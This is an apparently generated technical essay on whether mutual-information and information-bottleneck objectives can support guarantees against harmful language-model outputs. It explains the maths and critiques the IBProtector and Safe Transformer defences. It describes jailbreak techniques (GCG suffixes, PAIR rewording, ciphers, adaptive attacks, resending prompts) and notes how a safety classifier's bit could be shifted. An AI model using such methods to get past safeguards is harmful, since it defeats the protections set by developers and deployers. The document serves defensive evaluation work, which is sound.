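# Can mutual information objectives support guarantees about blocking harmful model outputs?

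## What mutual information measures and what a guarantee has to say

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. Some researchers train defences for large language models to lower a mutual information, for instance the one between a user's prompt and the part of it that the model reads. They present the result as principled protection against harmful outputs. Judging such a claim requires a working understanding of mutual information and a clear idea of what a guarantee about outputs would look like.

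### Jailbreaks and attack success rates

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as one for a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce the refused output. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes it as a transformation in which the attacker turns a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse into another prompt. Early jailbreaks asked the model to play a character without rules. Later ones append a string of tokens that a search program found, exploit weak spots in other languages, or work up to the request over several turns. A judge, usually another model, then compares the reply with the original harmful prompt and returns true or false.

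Most evaluations summarise their results as one number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a test that yield a harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that some studies sample one reply per harmful request, while others sample hundreds and count the request as broken if any reply is harmful. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the same model can look nearly safe by the first method and nearly defenceless by the second. The judges that label replies as harmful also make mistakes, and their mistakes differ between models. In an example constructed in the paper, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

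Testers can also report how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran identical tests on four leading models, looking for reliable jailbreaks for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. These results are useful for choosing a model, but they show only that the testers did not break the last two with the methods and budget they used.

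### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

We can illustrate the definitions with a toy model that receives four prompts, each equally often, and either helps or refuses. X is the prompt and R is the reply.

| Prompt | Chance of help | Chance of refusal | KL divergence from the overall mix, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about bread | 1 | 0 | 0.678 |
| A question about trains | 1 | 0 | 0.678 |
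| A request for a phishing email | 0 | 1 | 1.415 |
| The same request plus an adversarial suffix | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.047 |
| All four together | 5/8 | 3/8 | average: 0.704 |

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely prompts have an entropy of 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to identify which one arrived. The reply has an entropy of 0.954 bits rather than 1 because help is somewhat more likely than refusal. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits.) For a discrete variable X, such as the prompt or the reply, nothing can reveal more information about X than its entropy, H(X).

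KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(r) log₂ [p(r) / q(r)]

It is zero only when the two are equal. The last column of the table compares the replies to each prompt with the overall mix of 5/8 help and 3/8 refusal. The result is log₂(1 ÷ 5/8) = 0.678 bits for the bread question and log₂(1 ÷ 3/8) = 1.415 bits for the plain phishing request. The jailbreak row has two terms, ½ log₂(½ ÷ 5/8) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ 3/8), which add up to 0.047 bits.

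Mutual information is the average of that column, weighted by how often each prompt arrives. Here I(X;R) = 0.704 bits. The same number comes out as a drop in uncertainty. The reply has 0.954 bits of entropy before anyone looks at the prompt. Afterwards only the jailbreak row leaves any doubt, one full bit of it a quarter of the time, and 0.954 − 0.250 = 0.704. In general,

I(X;R) = H(R) − H(R|X) = D( p(x,r) ‖ p(x)p(r) )

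where H(R|X) is the uncertainty about R that remains once X is known. The right-hand side compares how prompts and replies really occur together with how they would if they had nothing to do with each other.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) lists two relevant properties of mutual information. It is zero if and only if the two variables are independent, and it doesn't change when the values of either variable are relabelled one-to-one. If we swap "help" and "refuse" everywhere in the table, the model refuses the bread question and writes the phishing email, but the mutual information is still 0.704 bits.

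The value also depends on how often each prompt occurs. If the jailbreak never occurs and the other three prompts are equally likely, the mutual information for the same model is 0.918 bits. A reported mutual information is therefore incomplete without the prompt distribution used to calculate it.

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) shows that comparing the rows with any distribution other than the true overall mix can only raise the average divergence. Measured against a fair coin, the four rows score 1, 1, 1 and 0 bits, for an average of 0.75 instead of 0.704. This is useful in training, where the true mix is often too hard to compute, because a more convenient distribution can only overestimate the average.

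### Data processing and the information bottleneck

The data processing inequality is the rule that processing a variable cannot add information about its source. If a filter computes Z from the prompt X, and the model computes its reply R from Z alone, then

I(X;R) ≤ I(X;Z)

Suppose a filter deletes suffixes before prompts reach the toy model. The two phishing prompts then become the same text, so Z takes three values with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and I(X;Z) falls from 2 bits to 1.5. The model refuses both phishing prompts, and its replies split evenly between help and refusal, so I(X;R) is 1 bit. This is below the 1.5-bit ceiling but above the unprotected model's 0.704 bits. Blocking the jailbreak raised the mutual information between prompt and reply because the reply no longer involves a coin toss. A claim that a defence "lowers mutual information" therefore means little unless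 the two variables are specified.

Which 1.5 bits should a filter keep? Shannon's theory gives no help with that, because he set out to study how to transmit information and left its value to the recipient aside. Tishby and colleagues wanted a quantitative notion of relevance. One of their examples is speech: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so a great deal of compression is possible without losing a word. It does lose the speaker's voice, though, which is fatal if the task is to identify the speaker. Their solution was to have the user supply another variable, Y, that fixes what is relevant, and then to look for a compressed version Z of X that minimises

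I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y)

This is the information bottleneck objective. The first term penalizes every bit kept about the input, and the second rewards bits that help to predict Y. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best solution maps every input to a single point, and as β grows without limit the representation becomes arbitrarily detailed. Some authors attach β to the compression term instead, in which case a large β means heavy compression. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the objective assumes a known joint distribution of X and Y, and that solving it for complicated distributions seems impossible even numerically.

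In 2015 the idea moved to deep networks. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated the layers of a network as a chain in which each layer sees only the one before it. The data processing inequality then applies at every step, so information about the label Y that one layer loses cannot come back in a later one. A good layer, on this view, keeps what predicts the label and drops as much else as it can. Their own wording for what a layer's compression does was cautious: "hopefully eliminating only irrelevant information". (A later claim, that ordinary training goes through a compression phase by itself, started a long dispute.)

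The hope that compression would also stop attacks comes from work on image classifiers. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) reasoned in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* that a noisy, compressed representation makes it harder to pass "small, idiosyncratic perturbations through the latent bottleneck". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models with the IBProtector filter in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*. The reasoning is that a proper answer does not depend on the adversarial part of a prompt, so a filter that keeps only what the answer needs should remove that part.

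### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee about harmful outputs is a sentence of this form:

for every prompt x in a stated set S, Pr(the reply to x is harmful) ≤ δ

The probability is over the model's randomness: a language model draws each token from a distribution, so one prompt can produce many replies. The bound has to hold for the worst x in S, including one that an attacker picked, and not just on average over prompts. A certificate is a proved upper bound of this kind. Anyone who offers one should be able to state S, the definition of "harmful", and δ.

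Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, take S to be all possible token strings, the most demanding choice. They also show how to choose the bound. A deployer who handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one bad response a year needs a bound of roughly 10⁻⁹, since a year holds about 3 × 10⁸ such requests. However, their certificate bounds the probability of each forbidden response separately. The probability of getting any forbidden response is the sum over all of them, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that this sum is infeasible to compute in practice because the number of forbidden strings grows exponentially with length.

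*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) uses a smaller S, the set of harmful prompts to which an attacker has added an adversarial sequence up to a defined length. The certificate concerns a filter's ability to detect these prompts. It does not apply when an attacker rewords the request itself, because the reworded prompt is outside S. This limit is not a defect as long as the definition of S is written down.

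A test result, unlike a guarantee, describes only the prompts that testers tried and the replies they sampled. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful queries to several small open models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per query, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per query, 74.0% had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

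Most of the rise for Llama is real unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's replies than on Olmo's. In principle, judge error could explain much of the rise, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of the queries. But the same judge scored Olmo, and false alarms there can account for 17.9% at most. Such small probabilities of harm add up at deployment scale. With a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, a model would produce an average of one harmful output a day.

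Statistical methods can turn test results into a bound on the probability of a harmful reply, but only for the prompt tested. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a classical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to repeated samples from one fixed prompt. If none of n replies is harmful, the upper limit on the probability of harm is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, 10,000 harmless replies give an upper limit of about 0.0005. The deployer above would need about 5.3 billion harmless replies to that one prompt to reach a limit of 10⁻⁹. The limit also applies only to the sampling settings used in the test. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt produced no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is).

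Testing more prompts this way doesn't produce a guarantee for every prompt either. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, and the full set of certificates took eight high-end GPUs about two weeks. The paper reports 99% confidence for each prompt separately and makes no joint claim. This is correct, because a 1% chance of error on each of 50 prompts guarantees only 50% confidence that all 50 statements hold.

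An average over prompts is also weaker than a guarantee because it can be low even when some prompts reliably cause harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query x its own probability p(x) of eliciting the bad behaviour. It distinguishes the worst-query risk, which is the largest p(x) among n sampled queries, from the aggregate risk, 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)), which is the chance that at least one of the n queries elicits the behaviour. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always elicits it and the rest never do. The average probability of harm is 0.0001, and a test on 100 random prompts will miss the bad prompt about 99 times out of 100, but an attacker who has found it will succeed every time.

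Jones and colleagues can forecast the worst-query risk from a small sample, and their forecasts are within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But they assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary traffic but fails for an adaptive attack, which somebody designs or optimises with the defence in place.

### Questions for an assessor

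Mutual information is an average over a stated distribution, while a guarantee is a bound that holds for every prompt in a stated set. Deriving a guarantee from mutual information requires answering the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. What formula does training really minimise, and how does it relate to the mutual information in the argument?
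2. Does that mutual information have a finite value that depends on the weights, in the network as people will run it?
3. If the researchers report that it fell during training, did it fall, or did their way of measuring produce the drop?
4. How large is the error of the estimate, and does any bound built on it survive an error of that size?
5. If the developers say they removed harmful information from the weights, how did they check that it is gone?
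6. Does a low value force down the probability of a harmful reply for every prompt, including prompts that an attacker writes against this very defence?
7. Who decided which information counts as harmful, and where does that decision enter the objective?
8. If some other method has to supply the bound, for which set S does it hold, how small is δ, and what does it cost in computing time and in ordinary requests refused?

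## Writing out what a defence minimises: compressing the prompt

The mutual information between two long texts can rarely be computed, so developers train a defence by minimising a surrogate loss, a computable formula that stands in for it. An assessor should write out that formula, check that it bounds the mutual information in the argument, and check that the rest of the model has no other access to the prompt. A defence can pass both checks and still fail under attack, as happened when researchers first tried the idea on image classifiers.

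### The variational bottleneck in image classifiers

Alemi and colleagues made the information bottleneck trainable in deep networks with a method they called the variational information bottleneck. An encoder turns each image x into a mean and a spread. The network draws a random code z from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread, and a small classifier q predicts the label y from z alone. In place of the true overall mix of codes, Alemi and colleagues compared each image's distribution with a fixed standard Gaussian r(z), and minimised the average of

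−log q(y|z) + β · D( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

Such a stand-in can only overestimate, so the average of D is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The classifier also has no access to the image except through Z.

In a test on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the bottleneck sat on top of a pretrained network. The best setting kept about 45 bits per photograph and classified 80.1% correctly. With β at zero, the code held over 10,000 bits and accuracy was slightly lower, at 78.9%.

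They then ran an attack that searches for a small pixel change to make the classifier call a photograph a soccer ball. It succeeded every time against two networks without a bottleneck, but on only 17 of 30 photographs against the bottleneck model, and the changes had to be three to seven times as large. In the other 13 cases, the classifier still gave a wrong label, though not the one the attacker had chosen. Forty-five bits leave an attacker plenty of room, since naming one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10.

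*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) used a tighter bound, which compares each code with the typical code for its class. The paper reported better robustness than a network trained on attacked images, even against the attack used to train that network.

Such results might reflect gradient obfuscation, also called gradient masking, rather than real robustness. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest. If training leaves the error surface flat or jagged, the attack can miss a damaging image even when one is close by. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) argued that this was not happening, because the bottleneck model was even better at resisting attack images made with other models, which need no gradient from the bottleneck model. I think this finding fits gradient obfuscation just as well,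 because an attack image designed for one network may not work on another.

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) tested the idea again with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they first let the attacker change each pixel by up to half its full range. That is enough to turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% accuracy of random guessing. The bottleneck models did beat it, so the attack was failing to find images that would have fooled them. They then switched to an attack with 40 small steps and a tighter limit on the changes, and accuracy fell to zero as they restarted it from more and more random points.

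On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the usual attack was so unreliable that some undefended networks scored higher than a network trained on attacked images. Under a stronger mix of attacks, the undefended networks dropped to zero accuracy. The bottleneck models varied greatly with the random training seed, and the best of them kept 15.8% accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive on whether a real gain remains. Their results don't directly refute the numbers in the 2020 papers, which used different networks, but they are a good reason to distrust those numbers.

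They also built a toy problem in which the ideal bottleneck is obvious. The label depends on the sign of one feature, which takes a large change to flip. A second feature has the matching sign 90% of the time and is easy to flip. A perfect code needs only one bit, the sign of the first feature. But the trained model used both features, so an attacker could fool it by slightly changing the second. Korshunova and colleagues could not say whether the training procedure, the approximate objective or something else caused this. They point out that the loss doesn't penalise mistakes on inputs near the training images, which lets the model put its decision boundaries anywhere.

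*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* combines the information bottleneck with knowledge from a robust pretrained model, so its good results are not evidence that compression alone works. *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information bottleneck defence, this time for text.

### How IBProtector filters a prompt

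Liu and colleagues applied the bottleneck to prompts. Their filter, IBProtector, sits in front of a target model and leaves that model's weights alone. If X is the full prompt, X_sub the part that gets through and Y the response the developers want, the stated aim is to minimise

α · I(X;X_sub) − I(Y;X_sub)

In use, the filter works as follows:

1. A small language model, the extractor, reads the prompt and gives each token t a keep-probability π_t between 0 and 1.
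2. For each token, the program draws a random bit that is 1 with probability π_t. (Statisticians call this a Bernoulli draw.) Together the bits form the mask M.
3. Tokens with a 1 pass through, and a full stop replaces each of the others.
4. The target model reads the resulting text and replies to it.

Training updates only the extractor, usually just its last layer and a small network on top, so it takes about 15 to 25 minutes. Three computable losses replace the two mutual information terms.

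The compactness loss pulls every keep-probability towards a fixed number r, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.5:

L_M = Σ [ π_t log(π_t / r) + (1 − π_t) log((1 − π_t) / (1 − r)) ]

This is the KL divergence between the mask's distribution and a series of independent coin tosses that come up "keep" with probability r.

The continuity loss discourages fragments by penalising jumps in the keep-probability from one token to the next. For a prompt of T tokens it is

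L_con = (1/T) Σ |π_{t+1} − π_t|

The continuity loss can never exceed 1, while L_M can reach 69 nats for a 100-token prompt. Unsurprisingly, changing the continuity loss's weight made little difference in the paper's tests.

The informativeness loss compares what the target model does with the filtered prompt X̃ and with the original:

L_info = −Σ log p(Y_t | X̃, Y_<t) + Σ D( f(X̃, Y_<t) ‖ f(X, Y_<t) )

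Here Y_<t is the part of the wanted response before token t, and f is the target model's distribution over the next token. The first sum is small when the filtered prompt makes the wanted response likely. The second keeps the model's behaviour close to what it would have been without the filter. This half of the surrogate is sound because the first sum is, on average, at least the conditional entropy H(Y|X_sub), and adding a divergence cannot lower it.

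The full loss is L_info + α(L_M + λL_con), with α at 0.5 and λ at 1.

The choice of Y matters most for the defence. Y is an ordinary answer when the prompt is an ordinary question, and a refusal when it is a jailbreak, so the extractor learns to mask whatever must be removed for the target model to refuse. Of the 1,200 training prompts, 400 were trivia questions and 800 were jailbreaks. Half of the jailbreaks came from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, and half from GCG, which searches for a suffix of tokens. The second sum in L_info works against the defence on the jailbreaks, at least at the start of the reply, because the unfiltered jailbreak makes the model comply.

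### What the mask loss leaves out

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues derive L_M as an upper bound on I(X;X_sub). Like Alemi and colleagues, they start with a convenient distribution Q and drop the term −D( P(X_sub) ‖ Q(X_sub) ), which is never positive. The derivation is correct up to this point.

Next they replace the sub-prompt with the mask. The justification is a chain X → M → X_sub, which would mean that the sub-prompt depends on the prompt only through the mask. If that were true, the data processing inequality would make the step valid. But the filter multiplies the mask by the prompt, so the surviving tokens come straight from X. The information that gets through has two parts:

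I(X;X_sub) ≤ I(X;M) + I(X;X_sub|M)

The first part is what the pattern of kept and masked positions reveals about the prompt. The second is what the kept tokens reveal, and L_M does not limit it.

The gap is easy to calculate for a prompt of 20 independent tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000. Each token carries log₂ 32,000 = 14.97 bits, which makes 299 bits in all. If every keep-probability is 0.5, the mask loss is exactly zero. Yet ten tokens get through on average, and they carry about 150 bits. The same calculation for other keep-probabilities, with r still at 0.5, gives:

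| Keep-probability of every token | Mask loss, in bits | Information that gets through, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 10.6 | 269 |
| 1 | 20 | 299 |

The loss is the same whether the defence blocks the whole prompt or lets all of it through. In this example, the loss exceeds the information that gets through only when the keep-probability is below about 5%. Real prompts are more predictable than random tokens, so they carry fewer bits, but the loss still doesn't count the information in the surviving tokens.

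Adding the average of −log Q(surviving tokens) to L_M gives a correct bound, and Q can be an ordinary language model. This would suit a defence against jailbreaks well, because the added term would be largest for the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces, to which a language model assigns very low probability.

Liu and colleagues avoided the true mutual information because they worried that it would favour predictable filler words over the informative ones that the target model needs, and they say openly that they modified the term. This is a reasonable design choice, but an assessor can't infer anything from a low L_M about how much of the prompt the target model reads. A guarantee that starts from a small I(X;X_sub) therefore can't rest on a low L_M.

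Liu and colleagues compared filtered prompts with the originals using two standard measures of text similarity. The scores were about the same as for prompts with a random 10% masked, which they take as a sign that the filter preserves the original information. It is odd to count this as a success if compression is supposed to provide the protection. In one of their examples, a request for help with manipulating stock prices comes with a nonsense suffix. The filter removes only the word "how" from the request and lets through "ancient", "Mountains" and "plant" from the suffix, but the model still refuses. In slides on the work, the team lists quantifying the amount of compression as future work.

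According to the published pseudocode, the filter draws a random mask both in training and in use, instead of keeping every token above some threshold. An attacker who resends a prompt therefore gets a new mask, so repeated attempts may help here too. If every prompt had a 19.2% chance of success on each draw, one of the average rates Liu and colleagues report, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 88% of the time.

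### Compression or training on refusals

Liu and colleagues tested the filter on two open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For PAIR and GCG, they used 120 harmful requests held out of training. They also tried three attacks that were not used to train the extractor. The table gives attack success rates, along with two comparisons. One is the target model fine-tuned on the same prompts and responses, with no filter. The other is RA-LLM, a defence that deletes tokens at random, here with a single random deletion per prompt.

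| Model and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Random deletion | IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, PAIR | 87.5% | 62.5% | 34.2% | 19.2% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 82.5% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Vicuna, unseen attacks | 88.6% | 26.8% | 54.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-2, PAIR | 67.5% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-2, GCG | 27.5% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2, unseen attacks | 29.0% | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

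IBProtector has the lowest rate in every row, so the filter has some effect. It is harder to tell how much of that effect comes from compression.

Fine-tuning Vicuna on refusals, with no bottleneck, lowers the success rate of the unseen attacks by 62 percentage points, compared with 70 for IBProtector. GPT-4 also rates the fine-tuned model's replies to these attacks as slightly less harmful (1.77 against 1.85, on a scale from 1 to 5). On PAIR, however, fine-tuning lowers the success rate by only 25 points, compared with 68 for IBProtector.

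Random deletion is also a useful comparison because a mask of independent coin tosses with probability r has a compactness loss of zero. Minimising the compactness loss alone would therefore turn IBProtector into a random filter. IBProtector adds a mask that depends on the prompt, and L_M penalises that dependence. The comparison is rough, because RA-LLM deletes tokens whereas IBProtector replaces them, but it suggests that the improvement over random masking comes from the informativeness loss, which uses refusals as targets.

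The cleanest test would be to train the same extractor with α set to zero and compare the results. Liu and colleagues remark that even then the extractor need not pass the whole prompt, because an unmasked jailbreak has a high informativeness loss. Training on the refusal targets alone can therefore lead the extractor to mask. When the researchers made α large, the model answered a far smaller share of ordinary questions.

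The choice of filler also matters, and mutual information can't account for it. Swapping one fixed symbol for another is only a relabelling, so it doesn't change the mutual information for a given mask, as long as the symbol doesn't occur in the prompt. Under PAIR, the attack success rate on Vicuna was 19.2% with full stops and 5.8% with spaces, while on Llama-2 it was 16.7% with full stops and 28.3% with spaces. Liu and colleagues ranked the fillers across all their measures and found no significant difference overall. But the Llama-2 result with spaces amounts to 34 successful attacks on 120 prompts, compared with 10 for the best fixed symbol on the same model.

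The success rates need some care because Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful mainly when the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot" or "unethical". In one of their PAIR examples against Llama-2, a content creator asks how to reach a large audience online. The undefended model gives ordinary advice about choosing a platform, which would count as a successful attack under this test. With the filter, the model declines and suggests asking more ethically.

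This example may not be unusual. PAIR had an attack success rate of 67.5% against the undefended Llama-2, but GPT-4 gave the model's replies an average harm score of only 1.617, where 1 means a plain refusal. Even if every failed attack scored 1, the "successful" ones averaged no more than 1.9, and a score of 2 still describes a reply without openly objectionable content. Much of the fall from 67.5% to 16.7% therefore comes from replies that weren't harmful to begin with. The same calculation gives about 3.3 for Vicuna, so the attacks on it were more serious. The helpfulness measure uses the same phrase list, so it shows only that the model didn't refuse trivia questions, not whether it answered them correctly.

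On GPT-4, IBProtector cut the success rate of requests encoded with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, from 56% to 24%. But Liu and colleagues applied the filter before they encoded the text. A real attacker would send the prompt already encoded, so the filter would have to work on the scrambled letters.

The results under an adaptive attack are the most relevant to a guarantee. With the defence inside the attacking loop, the success rate fell from 92% to 52% on Vicuna and from 52% to 36% on Llama-2. That is a real reduction, but a defence that fails about half the time does not reliably block attacks. Liu and colleagues write that the filter highlights the harmful part of a prompt, while "the primary defense relies on the target large model itself". The highlighting therefore does not help if the target model would comply with a plainly worded request.

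### A code with a countable number of bits

A code that can take only N values caps information without any surrogate loss, because it carries at most log₂ N bits whatever the network's weights are. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) puts such a code in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model.

An encoder reads the internal states from the lower half of the network and produces a code for each token position. The first bit, the safety bit s, is 1 if the encoder classifies the prompt as safe and 0 otherwise. The other H bits, called u, are supposed to carry what the model needs to write a reply. This caps the code at 1 + H bits per position without any estimation.

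Feng and colleagues trained the system in two stages. First the encoder learned to classify 36,000 prompts, half safe and half unsafe. Then the upper half of the network learned to respond according to the bit s. They trained it on each of 9,000 ordinary prompts twice, once with s = 1 and a helpful answer and once with s = 0 and a stock refusal. Because the prompt was the same both times, the network could only use s to determine which response to give.

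In use, the cap is much tighter than 1 + H. The program draws the u bits at random, independently of the prompt, and every position shares the same s, so the entire code carries at most one bit about the prompt.

Yet the model still answers questions, which would be impossible from one bit alone. It solved 24% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 36% for the original model. When Feng and colleagues fixed s at 1 and drew u at random ten times, the model gave the same reply every time to a question about the capital of France. For an open request, such as tips for staying healthy, the wording varied between draws. Feng and colleagues conclude that u affects style but not factual content.

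The upper half of the network receives its input through cross-attention, in which queries determine how to weigh a set of values. The values come from the code, but the queries come from the uncompressed states of the lower half. These queries can carry information about the prompt, and the model's answers show that they carry a good deal of it. The cap on the code is correct, but it doesn't limit how much information about the prompt reaches the upper half, so the data processing inequality gives no one-bit limit on the reply.

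Safe Transformer works as a classifier attached to a switch. Feng and colleagues tested the switch on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe ones:

| Setting | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Safety bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Safety bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Safety bit set by the classifier | 32.4–32.8% | 99.5% |

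The switch is very reliable. With the bit at 0 the model refused everything, and with the bit at 1 it behaved almost like the original. This is useful in practice because an operator can read the decision and override it. The classifier is the weak part. It rejected about two thirds of the safe prompts in XSTest, including a question about how to kill a Python process. Those prompts are deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones, so the classifier should reject a smaller share of safe prompts in ordinary traffic.

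The average jailbreak success rate over three sets of harmful questions and four prompt templates fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. A version fine-tuned only on helpful answers had a rate of 16.6%. Its training didn't include the 18,000 unsafe prompts used to train the classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

Most of the remaining successes came from adding the template's suffix to questions from the AdversarialQA set, where 18.6% to 20.4% of attacks succeeded, against 5.8% for the fine-tuned version. Feng and colleagues suggest that these questions differ from the classifier's training data and that the suffix shifts its score further. If the model always refuses when the bit is 0, as it did on XSTest, the classifier must have wrongly marked every successful prompt as safe. The one-bit cap held throughout, but an attacker only has to change that bit. These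 suffixes came from a fixed template, and someone with access to the weights could search directly for suffixes that shift the classifier's score.

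## Checking that the quantity is defined in the network

A bound on a mutual information is of no use if training can't change the mutual information itself. This is the normal situation in a deterministic network, which has fixed weights and no internal randomness. Each input X then gives exactly one representation Z, the vector of activations that the network computes at some layer. Someone who knows X has no uncertainty left about Z, so H(Z|X) is zero and, for discrete inputs,

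I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = H(Z)

### Infinite or constant information

Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and the network halves it, so Z = X/2. Each binary digit of X carries one bit of information. Doubling Z recovers every digit of X, and there are infinitely many, so I(X;Z) is infinite. It is still infinite if the network shrinks X much further, to Z = X/1000, because multiplying Z by 1000 recovers X.

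Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that this holds beyond the toy case. The information is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights if the input distribution is at least partly continuous and the network uses a suitable activation function (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies), such as tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU. Any finite estimate computed from data is therefore wrong, and mostly reflects the estimator and the dataset. Ordinary ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, can behave differently because it can send a whole range of inputs to a single value.

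With discrete inputs, the mutual information is finite but usually constant. If every input has its own representation, Z identifies X and I(X;Z) = H(X). For 4,096 equally likely images, that is 12 bits at every layer, both before and after training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that a deterministic network can store its input in arbitrarily fine variations of Z, so even a layer with fewer neurons than the one before it can preserve all the information about the input.

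### Whether two prompts can share a representation

Prompts are discrete, so I(X;Z) can only fall below H(X) if different prompts end up with the same representation. This seems plausible in a transformer, since its normalisation steps discard the scale of a vector and its attention layers average over many tokens. However, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost never happens. Injective means that no two inputs have the same output. Their theorem concerns the final representation at the last token of the prompt, and it makes these assumptions:

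- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chat models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Every component is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. ReLU fails this test, but Nikolaou and colleagues find that the activation functions in modern language models pass it.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
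- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

With probability one over the initial weights, every prompt then has its own representation.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making one attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same representation, and because there are finitely many prompts, the same holds for all pairs at once. Gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't create such collisions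 either.

I(X;Z) therefore equals H(X) for any distribution of prompts, so a defence cannot lower I(X;Z) in such a model. The same is true at earlier layers if Z contains the representations at all token positions.

The proof covers only gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss, in full or in mini-batches. Developers mostly use other optimisers, such as Adam, and a defence adds its own term to the loss. Tests on trained models partly make up for this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, both far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They also took ten prompts with very similar representations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collision among more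 than 343 billion pairs per model.

### Finite precision

The theorem is about real numbers, but transformers operate on a finite number of bits, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, so some prompts must share a representation. The last-token representation in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which can store 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry just under 17 bits, so beyond about 3,860 tokens there are more possible prompts than representations.

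This does little to help a defence. Nearly all of those prompts are random strings that nobody will send, and collisions among them hardly affect the mutual information on realistic text. The count also covers only the last position. When the model generates the rest of its reply, it uses stored values from every position in the prompt, and each position has its own 65,536 bits.

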